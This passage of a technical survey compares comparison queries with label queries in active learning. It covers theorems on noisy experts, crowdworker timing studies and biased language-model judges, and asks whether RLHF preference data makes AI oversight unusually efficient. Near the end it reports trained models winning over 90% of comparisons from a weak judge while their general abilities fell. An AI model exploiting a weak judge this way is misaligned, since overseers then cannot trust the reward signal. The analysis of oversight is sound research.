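2. Find the order that disagrees with as few of the answers as possible. An algorithm by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel does this with about n log n comparisons, for a fixed λ. With high probability, no point is more than about log n places from its true position.
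3. Draw 32k + 16 new points, where k is the inference dimension. Place each one by comparing it with whole blocks of the sorted sample and taking the majority within each block.
4. Keep about 4k of the new points that lie several blocks apart from one another and from the boundary. Their labels and order are almost certainly right.
5. Infer as many labels as possible from these points, then start again on the rest.

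In the third step, the learner asks the expert whether x is above each of the points around y, since repeating the question about y itself wouldn't help. If the errors in those answers are independent, the majority answer is as trustworthy as a majority of repeated answers.

The new points are necessary because the usual counting argument treats all the points alike. An extra point in the original sample might change the best order, but each new point goes into the list independently of the others. Using new points makes each round less productive. For half-planes, the learner draws 176 new points to obtain 20 clean ones. The proof guarantees that a round labels more than 1/60 of the remaining points on average, compared with 3/4 when the answers are perfect.

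Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of questions is on the order of

(k/λ¹⁰) · log(1/ε) · log²(1/δ_r) · log(1/δ_u),

where δ_r and δ_u are two allowances for failure. For random data from log-concave distributions (and some with heavier tails), d takes the place of k and log(1/ε) becomes log³(1/ε). So bounded noise doesn't destroy the logarithmic rate.

However, the dependence on λ is severe. With 10% errors, 1/λ¹⁰ is about 9,500, and with 25% errors it is about a million. The computing time is a polynomial raised to a power of roughly 1/λ⁵, which is about 98 for 10% errors. Hopkins and colleagues call the algorithm computationally efficient, but only when λ shrinks very slowly as the target error shrinks. The theorem shows how the number of questions grows but does not provide a practical method.

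### What "reliable" still means

No learner can be guaranteed never to make a mistake when its expert may answer wrongly. Hopkins and colleagues replace that guarantee with two weaker ones. With probability at least 1 − δ_r, the learner makes no mistake on any point, including points it has never seen. With probability at least 1 − δ_u, it abstains on at most a share ε of the data.

This guarantee is still stronger than the usual one, which permits some wrong labels in every run. But with δ_r = 1%, one run in a hundred may contain mistakes, possibly throughout a whole cone, and the learner's output doesn't show which run that is. Making δ_r smaller requires more questions, and δ_r = 0 can't be achieved.

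With labels alone, even the weaker promise can be impossible. On the circle, no finite number of label queries lets a learner classify half the points with a 75% chance of making no mistake, even if the expert never errs, because any point the learner hasn't queried may be the single negative one.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about the expert. The learner has to know λ, because it uses λ to choose its sample and block sizes. If it overestimates the expert's accuracy, it may use answers that it should have discarded. Each answer must also be more likely right than wrong. Suppose someone underrates every film in a foreign language. Comparing one of those films with a hundred others then gives a hundred answers with the same bias, so taking the majority doesn't correct the mistake.

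### Learning from coin flips

Under Tsybakov noise, the sorting algorithm can fail because points with nearly equal scores may come out in any order. Hopkins and colleagues use this randomness to find such points. If the scores in a group are almost equal, the answers are nearly random and each point beats about half of the others, whereas if the scores are well spread out, the top points win most of their comparisons. The learner can therefore search the sample for groups in which every point wins about half the time, and conclude that most of the points in such a group have nearly the same score.

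Exact comparisons never reveal that two scores are close, and it is valuable information. If two points have nearly equal scores, so do the points on the line through them, for some distance beyond either end. In d dimensions, suppose that every score is at least γ in absolute value and that all the scores in a group are within γ/d of one another. The learner finds the group's label by majority vote. It can then give that label to any point of the form

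y = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n,

where the coefficients add up to 1 and their absolute values add up to at most d + 1. To see why, suppose the group is positive. The negative coefficients add up to at most d/2 in size, so they can pull the score of y at most (d/2) · (γ/d) = γ/2 below the lowest score in the group, which leaves it above 0. Any group of this kind with more than about 24d log(d + 1) points contains one whose label follows from the others. If the learner finds no such group, it sorts the sample and uses points that are far apart in the order, much as before.

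With a margin γ and a finite inference dimension, the number of questions again grows only as log(1/ε), even though comparisons between nearly tied points are still answered at random. Hopkins and colleagues compare this with using labels alone on a version of the cube in which each corner is a small ball. A reliable learner that uses only labels needs at least 2^(d−1) of them there, while one that also uses comparisons needs a number of queries polynomial in d.

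### When noise removes the logarithmic rate

Without a margin, some points lie so close to the boundary that their labels are almost random, and then even perfect comparisons can't preserve the logarithmic rate. Comparisons reveal nothing about the offset, so the learner has to find it from labels. To place the boundary within ε, it has to learn from labels that are right with probability only about 1/2 + ε^(κ−1). Telling such a coin from a fair one takes about

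(1/ε)^(2κ−2)

flips. Xu and colleagues prove that in the worst case any learner needs at least this many labels, up to a constant, however many comparisons it makes. With κ = 1 the expression is 1 and the logarithmic rate survives. At an error of 1%, it is 100 for κ = 1.5 and 10,000 for κ = 2.

Comparisons still reduce the effect of the dimension d on the number of questions. With labels alone, the lower bound is about d times this expression. For halfspaces through the origin on log-concave data, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues needs about d plus this expression. With d = 100, κ = 1.5 and ε = 1%, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. But the share of wrong comparisons must then be at most on the order of ε^(2κ), which is one in a million in this example.

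Hopkins and colleagues show that the problem also arises with ordinary data. They spread the points evenly over a square and consider two parallel boundaries a distance 2ε apart. If both labels and comparisons have Tsybakov noise with parameter κ, each answer gives little evidence about which boundary is correct. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(κ−1) questions for κ between 1 and 2, and 1/ε for larger κ.

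Their own reliable learner is far from this bound. Without a margin, the number of questions it needs grows like (1/ε)^(14(κ−1)), which is 10²⁸ for κ = 2 and ε = 1%. The learner improves on the best label-only method they cite only when κ is below 15/14, and they conclude that the main benefit of comparisons under this kind of noise is reliability.

### Pairs that the learner didn't choose

A passive learner, which receives random pairs with the expert's answers, can do even worse. Ge and colleagues study one that must predict which of two new options the expert truly prefers. If the answers are perfect, the usual passive sample size is enough. They prove that with Bradley–Terry noise, the required sample size grows exponentially in 1/ε for some distributions. In their proof, the learner only ever sees one pair, whose scores are so close that the answers are almost fair coin flips.

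This lower bound counts every wrong prediction equally, even when the expert is nearly indifferent between the two items. Such mistakes may do little harm where only large differences in score matter. Ge and colleagues also show that a polynomial number of pairs is enough if the data are spread smoothly, without too much probability in any thin slice or far from the centre.

Estimating the weights themselves is harder for a passive learner, even when the expert never errs. For example, if one option in every pair is better on all features, any set of positive weights gives the same answers. A learner that can choose any pair avoids this problem, and Ge and colleagues show that it can estimate the weights efficiently with or without noise.

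## Are comparisons easier to answer than labels?

People argue that comparisons are easier to answer than labels and that they let a learner ask fewer questions. The theorems support only the second claim. They count every question equally, however long it takes to answer, and the reduction in questions comes from the geometry of the points. Only experiments can show which kind of question is easier, and the result may vary from task to task. Whether comparisons save money depends on both what each one costs and how many labels it replaces, so a comparison that costs more than a label can still save money if it replaces hundreds.

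### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to one of two versions of a task. In the rating version, workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of each person in ten photographs. In the comparison version, workers saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number, such as the older of two people.

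Ratings contain more information than comparisons if people compare two items by rating each one and subtracting, with the same errors as when they write the ratings down. In that case, anyone who has the ratings can also work out the order. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption by turning ratings into comparisons. If a worker guessed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, that counted as choosing the second. A tie counted as half an error.

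The error rates below come from a fuller version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Taglines and search results have no right answers, so for those two tasks the table gives the share of answers on which workers disagreed. The last two columns show the median time for the whole task divided by the number of questions in it.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
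|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | – | – |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 79 | 66 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 50 | 34 |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small. If we treat the answers as independent, the gap for piano notes is about 2.4 standard errors, while the gaps for ages, distances and spelling are all below 1.3. The error rates for individual tasks also changed between versions of the study. For rating distances, the error rate was 46% in the first version and 20% in the later one.

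*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of the experiments, leaving out the circles. It tests whether the 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 converted ratings could have come from the same distribution, by checking how large a difference appears when the two groups are shuffled at random. For all six tasks together, the p-value is 0.003, so people seem to compare items differently from how they rate them. When each task is tested separately, only the age task shows a clear difference. The test detects any difference between the two sets of answers, but it doesn't show which set is more accurate.

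### How long one answer takes

Workers finished the comparison version of every task in 44% to 73% of the time that the rating version took. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are typically faster to collect. That is true for someone who wants to know which of two items is larger, because they would otherwise need to collect two ratings.

An active learner pays for each question, though, and the comparison version had half as many questions. Ten photographs make ten ratings but only five pairs. The number of answers in the reanalysis confirms this, with 225 comparisons and 275 converted ratings from 100 workers, or five each. Per question, a comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a rating in the six tasks for which these counts are available. It was faster for ages, about equal for piano notes and slower for the other four. A worker has to look at two items to answer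 a comparison, so this isn't surprising. (Any time spent on reading the instructions also makes the shorter version look slower per question.)

### Combining several people's answers

A single rating carries more information than a single comparison, so a lower error rate doesn't show which is more useful. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore also measures how well the true values can be recovered from the answers of five workers, drawn at random from each group 100 times. For distances, the estimates from comparisons put roughly 77% of all pairs in the right order, and those from ratings put 54%. The figures are 76% and 65% for piano notes, and 64% and 56% for spelling. The estimates from comparisons used half as many answers. They also had lower squared error for distances and piano notes, while those from ratings had very slightly lower squared error for spelling.

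The result for distances is odd, because the same kind of ratings ordered 80% of consecutive pairs correctly before being combined. The estimate from ratings is close to an average, which one wild guess can distort, so part of the advantage of comparisons may come from the choice of estimator.

The theory does little to predict which method will do better on a new task. With Gaussian errors and n answers about d items, the average squared error per item scales as d/n for both methods, so the choice depends on how noisy one answer of each kind is. But the bounds are too loose to show how much less noisy a comparison has to be for comparisons to do better. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the upper bound in the first version of the study is more than 500 million times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both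 methods on a few items with known answers.

### Ratings are not labels

These experiments have two limitations. Different people did the comparisons and the ratings, although random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. More importantly, raters had to give a number, while someone answering a label query only has to decide which side of a boundary the score is on. Someone whose guess of a person's age is off by five years will still usually be right about whether that person is over 40. Labels may therefore be quicker and more accurate than the ratings in the table.

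Questions are also harder when the scores are close to each other or to the boundary. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which uses the data on distances, piano notes and spelling, notes that the pairs in those tasks were random, whereas an active learner's questions get harder as it goes on. In the half-plane algorithm, the cones leave out every point closer to the boundary than their tips, so the hardest points tend to remain until the later rounds, when the learner has to label and compare them.

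### A blur between a 5 and a 7

The best-known case of a query learner failing with human experts involved labels. Eric Baum had proved that a learner can train small neural networks efficiently if it can request labels for points it makes up. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported that in tests the method could also learn far more complicated functions than the proof covered.

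Lang and Baum then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions. According to Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently. A learner produces such images when it searches for a boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a 5 and a 7.

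If people struggled because the images were artificial, a learner can avoid the problem by taking every question from the pool. Kane and colleagues also suggest that a generative model could turn the learner's invented points into realistic examples. But people may instead have struggled because the images were near the boundary of a concept. Angluin and colleagues cite work in cognitive psychology showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where such a boundary lies. In that case, real points and realistic invented ones near the boundary would also be hard to label.

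Angluin and colleagues respond by letting the expert say "I don't know" about some points, which the learner's final rule may label either way. They show that a learner can still identify some kinds of Boolean formula efficiently. The near-optimal learners for point location rely on labels for invented points, and the experiment with digits is good evidence against doing so. It isn't evidence that comparisons are easier, because nobody in it was asked to compare two images.

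### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. The same model can answer both comparison and labelling questions about the same items, so differences between groups of people don't affect the results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used this design to test whether irrelevant features affect the judgements. The models either scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7, or saw two answers together and chose the better one or declared a tie.

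The first experiment used pairs of answers that were equally good by design. Each prompt had three formatting rules, and a program checked that the answers followed all of them. One answer in each pair was then made more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judges were told to assess only the formatting. When the four judges scored each answer on its own, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they saw the two answers together, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

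In the second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer each judge preferred in ordinary pairs, then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the three features. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing, but in only 9% when scoring. Larger models did not do consistently better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge switched more often than the 3-billion-parameter one (38% against 33%), but the larger Qwen judge switched less often than the smaller one (32% against 38%).

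A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, because Tripathi and colleagues measure how far the judges move from their first choice without claiming that the first choice was right. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score will also rarely switch, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences. But these objections don't easily explain the ties in the first experiment, where the judges should have found no difference. All four models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may behave differently.

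These results are compatible with the ones from Mechanical Turk, where one item in most pairs had the larger number. When two items are nearly equal on the quality that matters, a judge who has to choose may decide based on some other difference. This risk is particularly high in active learning because the learner often needs close comparisons.

Such errors can also be consistent. If assertiveness is one of the features in x, a judge who likes assertive answers responds as though w had a larger weight on that feature. The comparisons then perfectly fit the wrong halfspace. The learner can detect the problem only if the judge's labels conflict with the comparisons.

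Comparisons have two further weaknesses that separate scores avoid. One is position bias, where the judge favours the answer in a certain place, such as the one it sees first. Tripathi and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and combined the results, so the 35% remains after this correction. They left out GPT models partly because their position bias was so strong. The other is that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Separate scores always produce a consistent order, so no scoring function can fit a cycle of strict preferences like this.

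The half-plane algorithm would never detect such a circle. To find the lowest of 30 points, it eliminates one point with each comparison and never compares that point again, so the answers it receives can't form a circle. Checking for circles would take extra comparisons.

### What price is worth paying?

Suppose a comparison costs c times as much as a label, all answers are correct, and a learner without comparisons would have to ask for every label in the pool. One round of the half-plane algorithm uses 30 labels and at most 29 comparisons. On average, it determines at least 25/31 of the labels of the other n − 30 points. The 30 labels cost nothing extra, because the learner without comparisons would have to buy them too. So the round pays for itself when

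(25/31)(n − 30) > 29c, which is about n > 30 + 36c.

The learner can repeat this test before each round and ask for the remaining labels when too few points are left. The table gives the smallest pool for which the first round is worthwhile and an upper bound on the average effort needed to label a million points.

| Cost of a comparison, in labels | Smallest pool that pays | Cost for a million points, in labels |
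|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 320 |
| 1 | 66 | 410 |
| 2 | 102 | 580 |
| 10 | 390 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3,626 | 13,000 |

For c = 1, the actual break-even point is much lower than the roughly 1,200 points implied by the looser bound on the number of rounds. For a million points, even comparisons that cost 100 times as much as labels reduce the total cost by almost 99%. On these worst-case pools, comparisons don't have to be easier than labels to be worthwhile.

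If we use the ratings from Mechanical Turk as a stand-in for labels, c is between 0.9 and 1.5, and the smallest pool for which comparisons are worth using has between 62 and 83 points. If a yes/no label took only a quarter as long as a rating, the smallest such pool would still have fewer than 250 points. Asking every comparison in both orders to correct for position bias doubles c.

The ratio c can also account for wrong answers. Suppose 20% of comparisons are wrong, as for piano notes, and the errors are independent. Taking the majority of 19 answers for each comparison makes all 29 comparisons right about 95% of the time. If labels need no repeats and each comparison answer takes as long as a label, then c = 19 and the threshold is about 710 points. If labels are equally noisy, they need repeats too, and c stays near 1.

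The calculation changes when labels alone already do well. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle, and a line separates the positive half from the negative half. A learner with only labels needs about three random queries to find both classes and about 18 more to locate the two boundaries between them by binary search. A single round of the half-plane algorithm uses 30 labels, so it does worse here even if its comparisons are not counted.

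On the bad sets in three dimensions, comparisons save at most half the questions, so they can't reduce the total effort once c reaches 2. The measured times suggest that c may well be between 1 and 2, in which case comparisons could save some effort, but less than half.

Some methods depend on comparisons being very easy to answer. The basic procedure of Xu and colleagues, which sorts the whole sample, makes more than ten comparisons per point for a sample of 10,000. It therefore takes less effort than labeling every point only if a comparison takes less than a tenth of the effort of a label. None of the tasks on Mechanical Turk came close to that ratio, though they used ratings instead of labels.

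## Are preference comparisons an unusually efficient form of AI oversight?

Developers already use comparisons on a large scale to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, or often another model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer uses the choices to train a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on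 the choices.

Since comparisons can reduce the number of questions from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), it is tempting to conclude that RLHF gives people an unusually efficient way to oversee AI systems. The theorems support this conclusion only if six premises hold:

1. The overseer's verdict on an output, acceptable or unacceptable, is the sign of a score f from a known class, such as the linear functions of some features.
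2. The overseer uses the same f to answer comparisons.
3. The learner asks for labels as well as comparisons.
4. The learner chooses its questions in the light of earlier answers.
5. The answers are correct, or wrong only in ways that the learner can correct.
6. The class has a finite inference dimension, or the data are well behaved.

RLHF usually leaves out the labels and the adaptive choice of questions. The other premises hold only partly or in special cases.

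### A ranking without a line

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons left only one unknown number for halfspaces, the offset b, but in RLHF they leave a separate unknown for every prompt, unless the reward model's form relates these unknowns to each other.

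This does no harm when the developer only wants to train the language model. The quantity c(x) adds the same amount to the reward whatever the model writes, so it doesn't affect which responses training favours. But an overseer deciding whether to release a response needs to know more than which of two responses is better, because both may be dangerous.

Labels can supply the missing cut-off, and the number of queries needed depends on what the prompts have in common. If the learner can already rank a million outputs on one scale, about 20 labels are enough to find the cut-off. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, and that the cut-off can fall anywhere in each group of eight. Once the responses to a prompt are in order, binary search finds its cut-off with at most four labels. But sorting eight responses can take 16 comparisons, so it would be less work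 to ask for all eight labels. Any saving has to come from features that let the learner use answers about one prompt to infer answers about another.

The theorems assume that the learner can compare any two points in the pool. RLHF could allow this by asking people to compare responses to different prompts, though it isn't obvious how someone should compare a medical answer with a poem.

### Do the comparisons follow the verdict?

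Melikidze and colleagues use a language model to rate each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average wins. Suppose response A gets 2 for truthfulness and 5, 4 and 5 for the rest, while response B gets 4, 4, 4 and 3. A wins, with an average of 4 against 3.75. An overseer who rejects anything below 3 for truthfulness would accept B and reject A.

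Given one label (B is acceptable) and one comparison (A ranks above B), a learner that assumes a single score would wrongly infer that A is acceptable too, and would then use A to infer the labels of other outputs. Asking which response is more truthful would remove this particular conflict. But if the overseer requires at least a 3 on all four criteria, the acceptable region has four boundaries, and no single linear score describes it.

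### How flexible is the reward model?

Neural reward models are usually too flexible for the inferences behind the theorems. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) use 68 answers to train a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 adjustable weights. A network this flexible can often fit every answer whichever label it gives a new output, so a learner that labelled only what it could prove would have to ask about nearly everything. The network still makes predictions, because training favours some of the functions that fit the answers over others, but they are not guaranteed to be right.

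Some methods for choosing comparisons avoid this problem by approximating the reward model with a simpler function near its current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers haven't fully studied how good these local approximations are.

The theorems' assumptions fit much better if the score is instead a linear function of fixed features, say 4,096 of them, each stored as a 16-bit whole number. The pigeonhole inequality of Kane and colleagues then bounds the inference dimension k by about 280,000. Their improved method draws 2k points per round, so a single round could take 560,000 labels and at least about as many comparisons. That is over a million queries, so although the inference dimension is finite, the theorem guarantees no saving over directly labeling a pool of a million outputs.

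The result is better for well-behaved random data. On log-concave data, the two-step learner of Hopkins and colleagues needs about d log(1/ε) questions, while a passive learner needs about d/ε labels. With 4,096 features and an error of 1%, that is about 27,000 questions instead of 410,000 labels, leaving out constants and smaller factors. But embeddings of text may fall into separate clusters, and a density with two well-separated peaks isn't log-concave. The reliable learner of Hopkins and colleagues works for many such distributions, but the number of questions it needs grows by another factor of log(1/ε).

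The ratio of d/ε to d log(1/ε) doesn't depend on d. It is about 3 at an error of 10%, 15 at 1% and 100 at 0.1%, so the saving is large only when the overseer needs high accuracy. The best reward model in the main comparison by Melikidze and colleagues scored about 0.63 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. This suggests that reward models often have error rates far above those at which the saving is large, although the score isn't the share of correct labels in a pool.

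### When the comparison is the label

Reward learning often aims to predict which of two responses the overseer prefers, rather than to sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) describe each pair of responses by a list of features z and assume that the probability of preferring the first response rises with w·z. The learner has to find the sign of w·z for every pair in the pool.

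In RLHF, each preference comparison is a label query about a pair of responses. A comparison query in the active learning sense would be a question about two pairs, such as whether A beats B by more than C beats D. RLHF doesn't usually include such questions, so theorems about adding comparison queries to label queries don't apply to it.

However, labels alone may be enough. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of z, so the boundary passes through the origin and neither answer has to be rare. If z has a suitable log-concave distribution and the answers are correct, Balcan and Long's method needs only about d log(1/ε) answers. In the worst case, as in the circle example, the learner may have to ask about every pair. This can happen if the pairs have features (cos t, sin t, 1) for n different angles t and the learner can't pair responses from different prompts.

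Zhao and Jun also show how noisy answers increase the number needed. In their example there are d pairs, each with its own feature, so an answer about one pair reveals nothing about the others. The overseer has a clear preference in every pair except one, where the scores differ by a small number γ. A standard design method reduces uncertainty about every pair and needs about d/γ² answers. Zhao and Jun's greedy method stops asking about a pair once the better response can be identified with high confidence, and needs about d + 1/γ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The near-tie needs 100 of the 200 answers, and the number it needs quadruples each time γ halves.

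Neither Zhao and Jun nor Zhou and Biyik cite the work on inference dimension, although this problem is close to learning halfspaces. Hopkins and colleagues give recommender systems as an example of where comparisons are useful, so applying their theorems to AI oversight goes beyond the use they name.

### Fixed data and moving targets

Melikidze and colleagues note that standard RLHF methods treat the set of comparisons as fixed. The exponential saving depends on choosing queries adaptively, which a fixed set rules out. Even with perfect labels and comparisons for every point in a random sample, a learner can need on the order of 1/ε points.

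An adaptive learner can ask its questions in batches instead of one at a time. In the half-plane algorithm, it could ask for all 30 labels and all 435 comparisons in a round at once. On average, about ten such batches, or 4,650 questions, would label a pool of a million points. Asking for every comparison takes several times as many questions as finding only the points nearest the boundary, but a team of annotators could answer each batch in parallel.

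Noise makes the adaptive choice of questions harder to analyse. The confidence bounds that Zhao and Jun use for noisy answers require questions that don't depend on earlier answers. Their algorithm with provable guarantees therefore finishes by asking all its adaptively chosen questions again and fitting the reward model to the new answers.

The outputs also change during RLHF. A guarantee of 1% error applies to new outputs from the distribution that supplied the pool, but training makes the language model produce more outputs that used to be rare. The reward model could be wrong about most of these and still meet the original guarantee. A reliable learner given correct answers and the right class of functions would still make no mistakes, but it might answer "I don't know" far more often. Some developers therefore collect new comparisons between the current model's outputs during training,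 which covers newer outputs but requires more questions.

### At most one bit

Zhou and Biyik say that preference comparisons are known to be inefficient because each answer provides at most one bit of information. A label has the same limit, while a rating from 1 to 5 can provide up to 2.3 bits. A comparison can still be more efficient than a label, because the learner may be able to find a comparison whose answer is uncertain when every available label is easy to guess.

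Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced around a circle, and either all of them are positive or exactly one is negative, with all 1,001 cases equally likely. Identifying the case takes about ten bits of information. The first label will almost certainly be positive, so it provides only 0.011 bits on average. A comparison of two well-chosen points could have either result, and the result shows which half of the circle contains the lowest-scoring point. Ten comparisons are enough to find that point, and its label then determines all the others.

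An answer that is hard to predict isn't always informative. When two responses are almost tied under the Bradley–Terry model, even someone who knew every score couldn't predict the choice, so the choice reveals almost nothing about the scores. Zhou and Biyik therefore choose questions by information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward function. With a 10% error rate, a yes/no answer can provide at most about 0.53 bits of information.

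An answer can also be informative without helping with the decision at hand. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons that help choose between two treatments for Parkinson's disease. A clinician sees two descriptions of how a patient might be doing and picks the better one. If no patient in the target group would have hallucinations under either treatment, asking how the clinician weighs hallucinations against tremor may reveal a lot about the clinician's preferences but nothing about which treatment to use.

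### Choosing comparisons for robots and clinicians

Researchers have used neural networks to choose comparisons since at least 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Zhou and Biyik cite the paper as an early use of ensemble disagreement, in which the learner trains several reward networks and selects the comparison on which their predicted answers vary most.

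Zhou and Biyik test newer methods on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, navigating a maze and twirling a pen with a robotic hand. Each question asks which of two short stretches of movement is better. The learner starts with eight answered questions, then picks 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A program answers according to the true reward but gets about 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. The score is how well the reward model predicts the answers to 3,000 other questions, in effect averaged over the whole run. The table shows how much this score improves when each method chooses questions by information gain instead of at random.

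| How the learner represents uncertainty | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Zhou and Biyik's subspace filter tracks uncertainty in 200 combinations of the network's weights instead of in every weight. When both methods choose their questions, it scores 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Choosing questions adds only 0.01 to the filter's score, so it would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble if it asked random questions. Learning better from the answers therefore mattered more here than choosing better questions.

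The choice of criterion also mattered. Of the three tested, only information gain let all five methods do at least about as well as they did with random questions. The better predictions had little effect on the final behaviour. Reward models from all five active methods led to similar performance on the control tasks, at or slightly below the level achieved by training on the true reward. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted those answers well, which they attribute to differences in people's preferences.

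Giordani and colleagues find larger gains. They simulate a clinician whose score is linear in 13 symptoms and complications, with weights that depend on the patient's age and sex. Every method starts with the same 20 random comparisons and then chooses from a pool of 1.37 million. The learner estimates how often one treatment's outcome would be preferable to the other's. The table gives the mean squared error of this estimate, multiplied by 1,000, for treatments that differ mildly.

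| Total comparisons | Random | Information about the clinician's score | Information about individual treatment comparisons | Information about the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 120 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Questions chosen for their relevance to the treatment effect give about the same error after 40 comparisons as random questions give after 120. When the treatments differ strongly, the chosen questions give an error of 1.3 after 80 comparisons, compared with 24.3 for random questions. When the treatments barely differ, all three active methods perform about equally well and still beat random questions.

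These results come close to the best case for active comparisons, because the simulated clinician has a single stable score and the learner's model of how mistakes arise fits the answers reasonably well. Real clinicians may disagree with one another, and Giordani and colleagues caution that descriptions with many more symptoms might be hard to compare in one judgement.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

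Melikidze and colleagues generate responses to each prompt with 30 language models, then choose two responses for the judge to compare. They use the resulting data to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average on four tests of language ability and 0.290 on the reward-model test.

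| How the pair is chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably strong and one probably weak response (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

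Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained much less, since the active methods needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full data set without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain comparison improved the reward model by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. It also produced a worse fine-tuned model than random choice did.

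The gain in fine-tuning doesn't seem to come from the mechanism in the theorems. The best fine-tuned model learned from pairs that nobody had judged. The developers assumed that the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than the response from the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The answer to such a comparison is easy to guess, so it carries little information in bits. DPO may still benefit from the pair because it shows the language model a clear contrast between good and bad writing. A data set that is efficient for fine-tuning can therefore be a poor source of information about what the overseer wants, as the last row's weak result for reward models suggests.

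This also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Zhao and Jun, who recommend asking about pairs whose order is still in doubt and report gains on real preference data. Their learner has to order every pair correctly, including close ones, whereas Melikidze and colleagues judge their data by the trained models' benchmark performance, for which the order of two similarly strong responses may matter little.

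Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that actively choosing comparisons gave no consistent improvement over random pairs when the responses came from the model in training. Their method selects the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. They tested it on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several automated judges, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model to the starting one. Each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

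The contrast with Melikidze and colleagues may be due to how much the responses vary in quality. Thirty models of different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, while a single model produces more similar ones, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so others might do better.

Active choice sometimes made training more stable. For Google's small Gemma-2B model, training on random pairs reduced average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, mainly because some runs collapsed, while active choice barely changed accuracy. Oh and colleagues also found that models could win over 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge while their general abilities fell sharply. Asking such a judge fewer questions would make training cheaper without improving the oversight.

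### How strong is the case?

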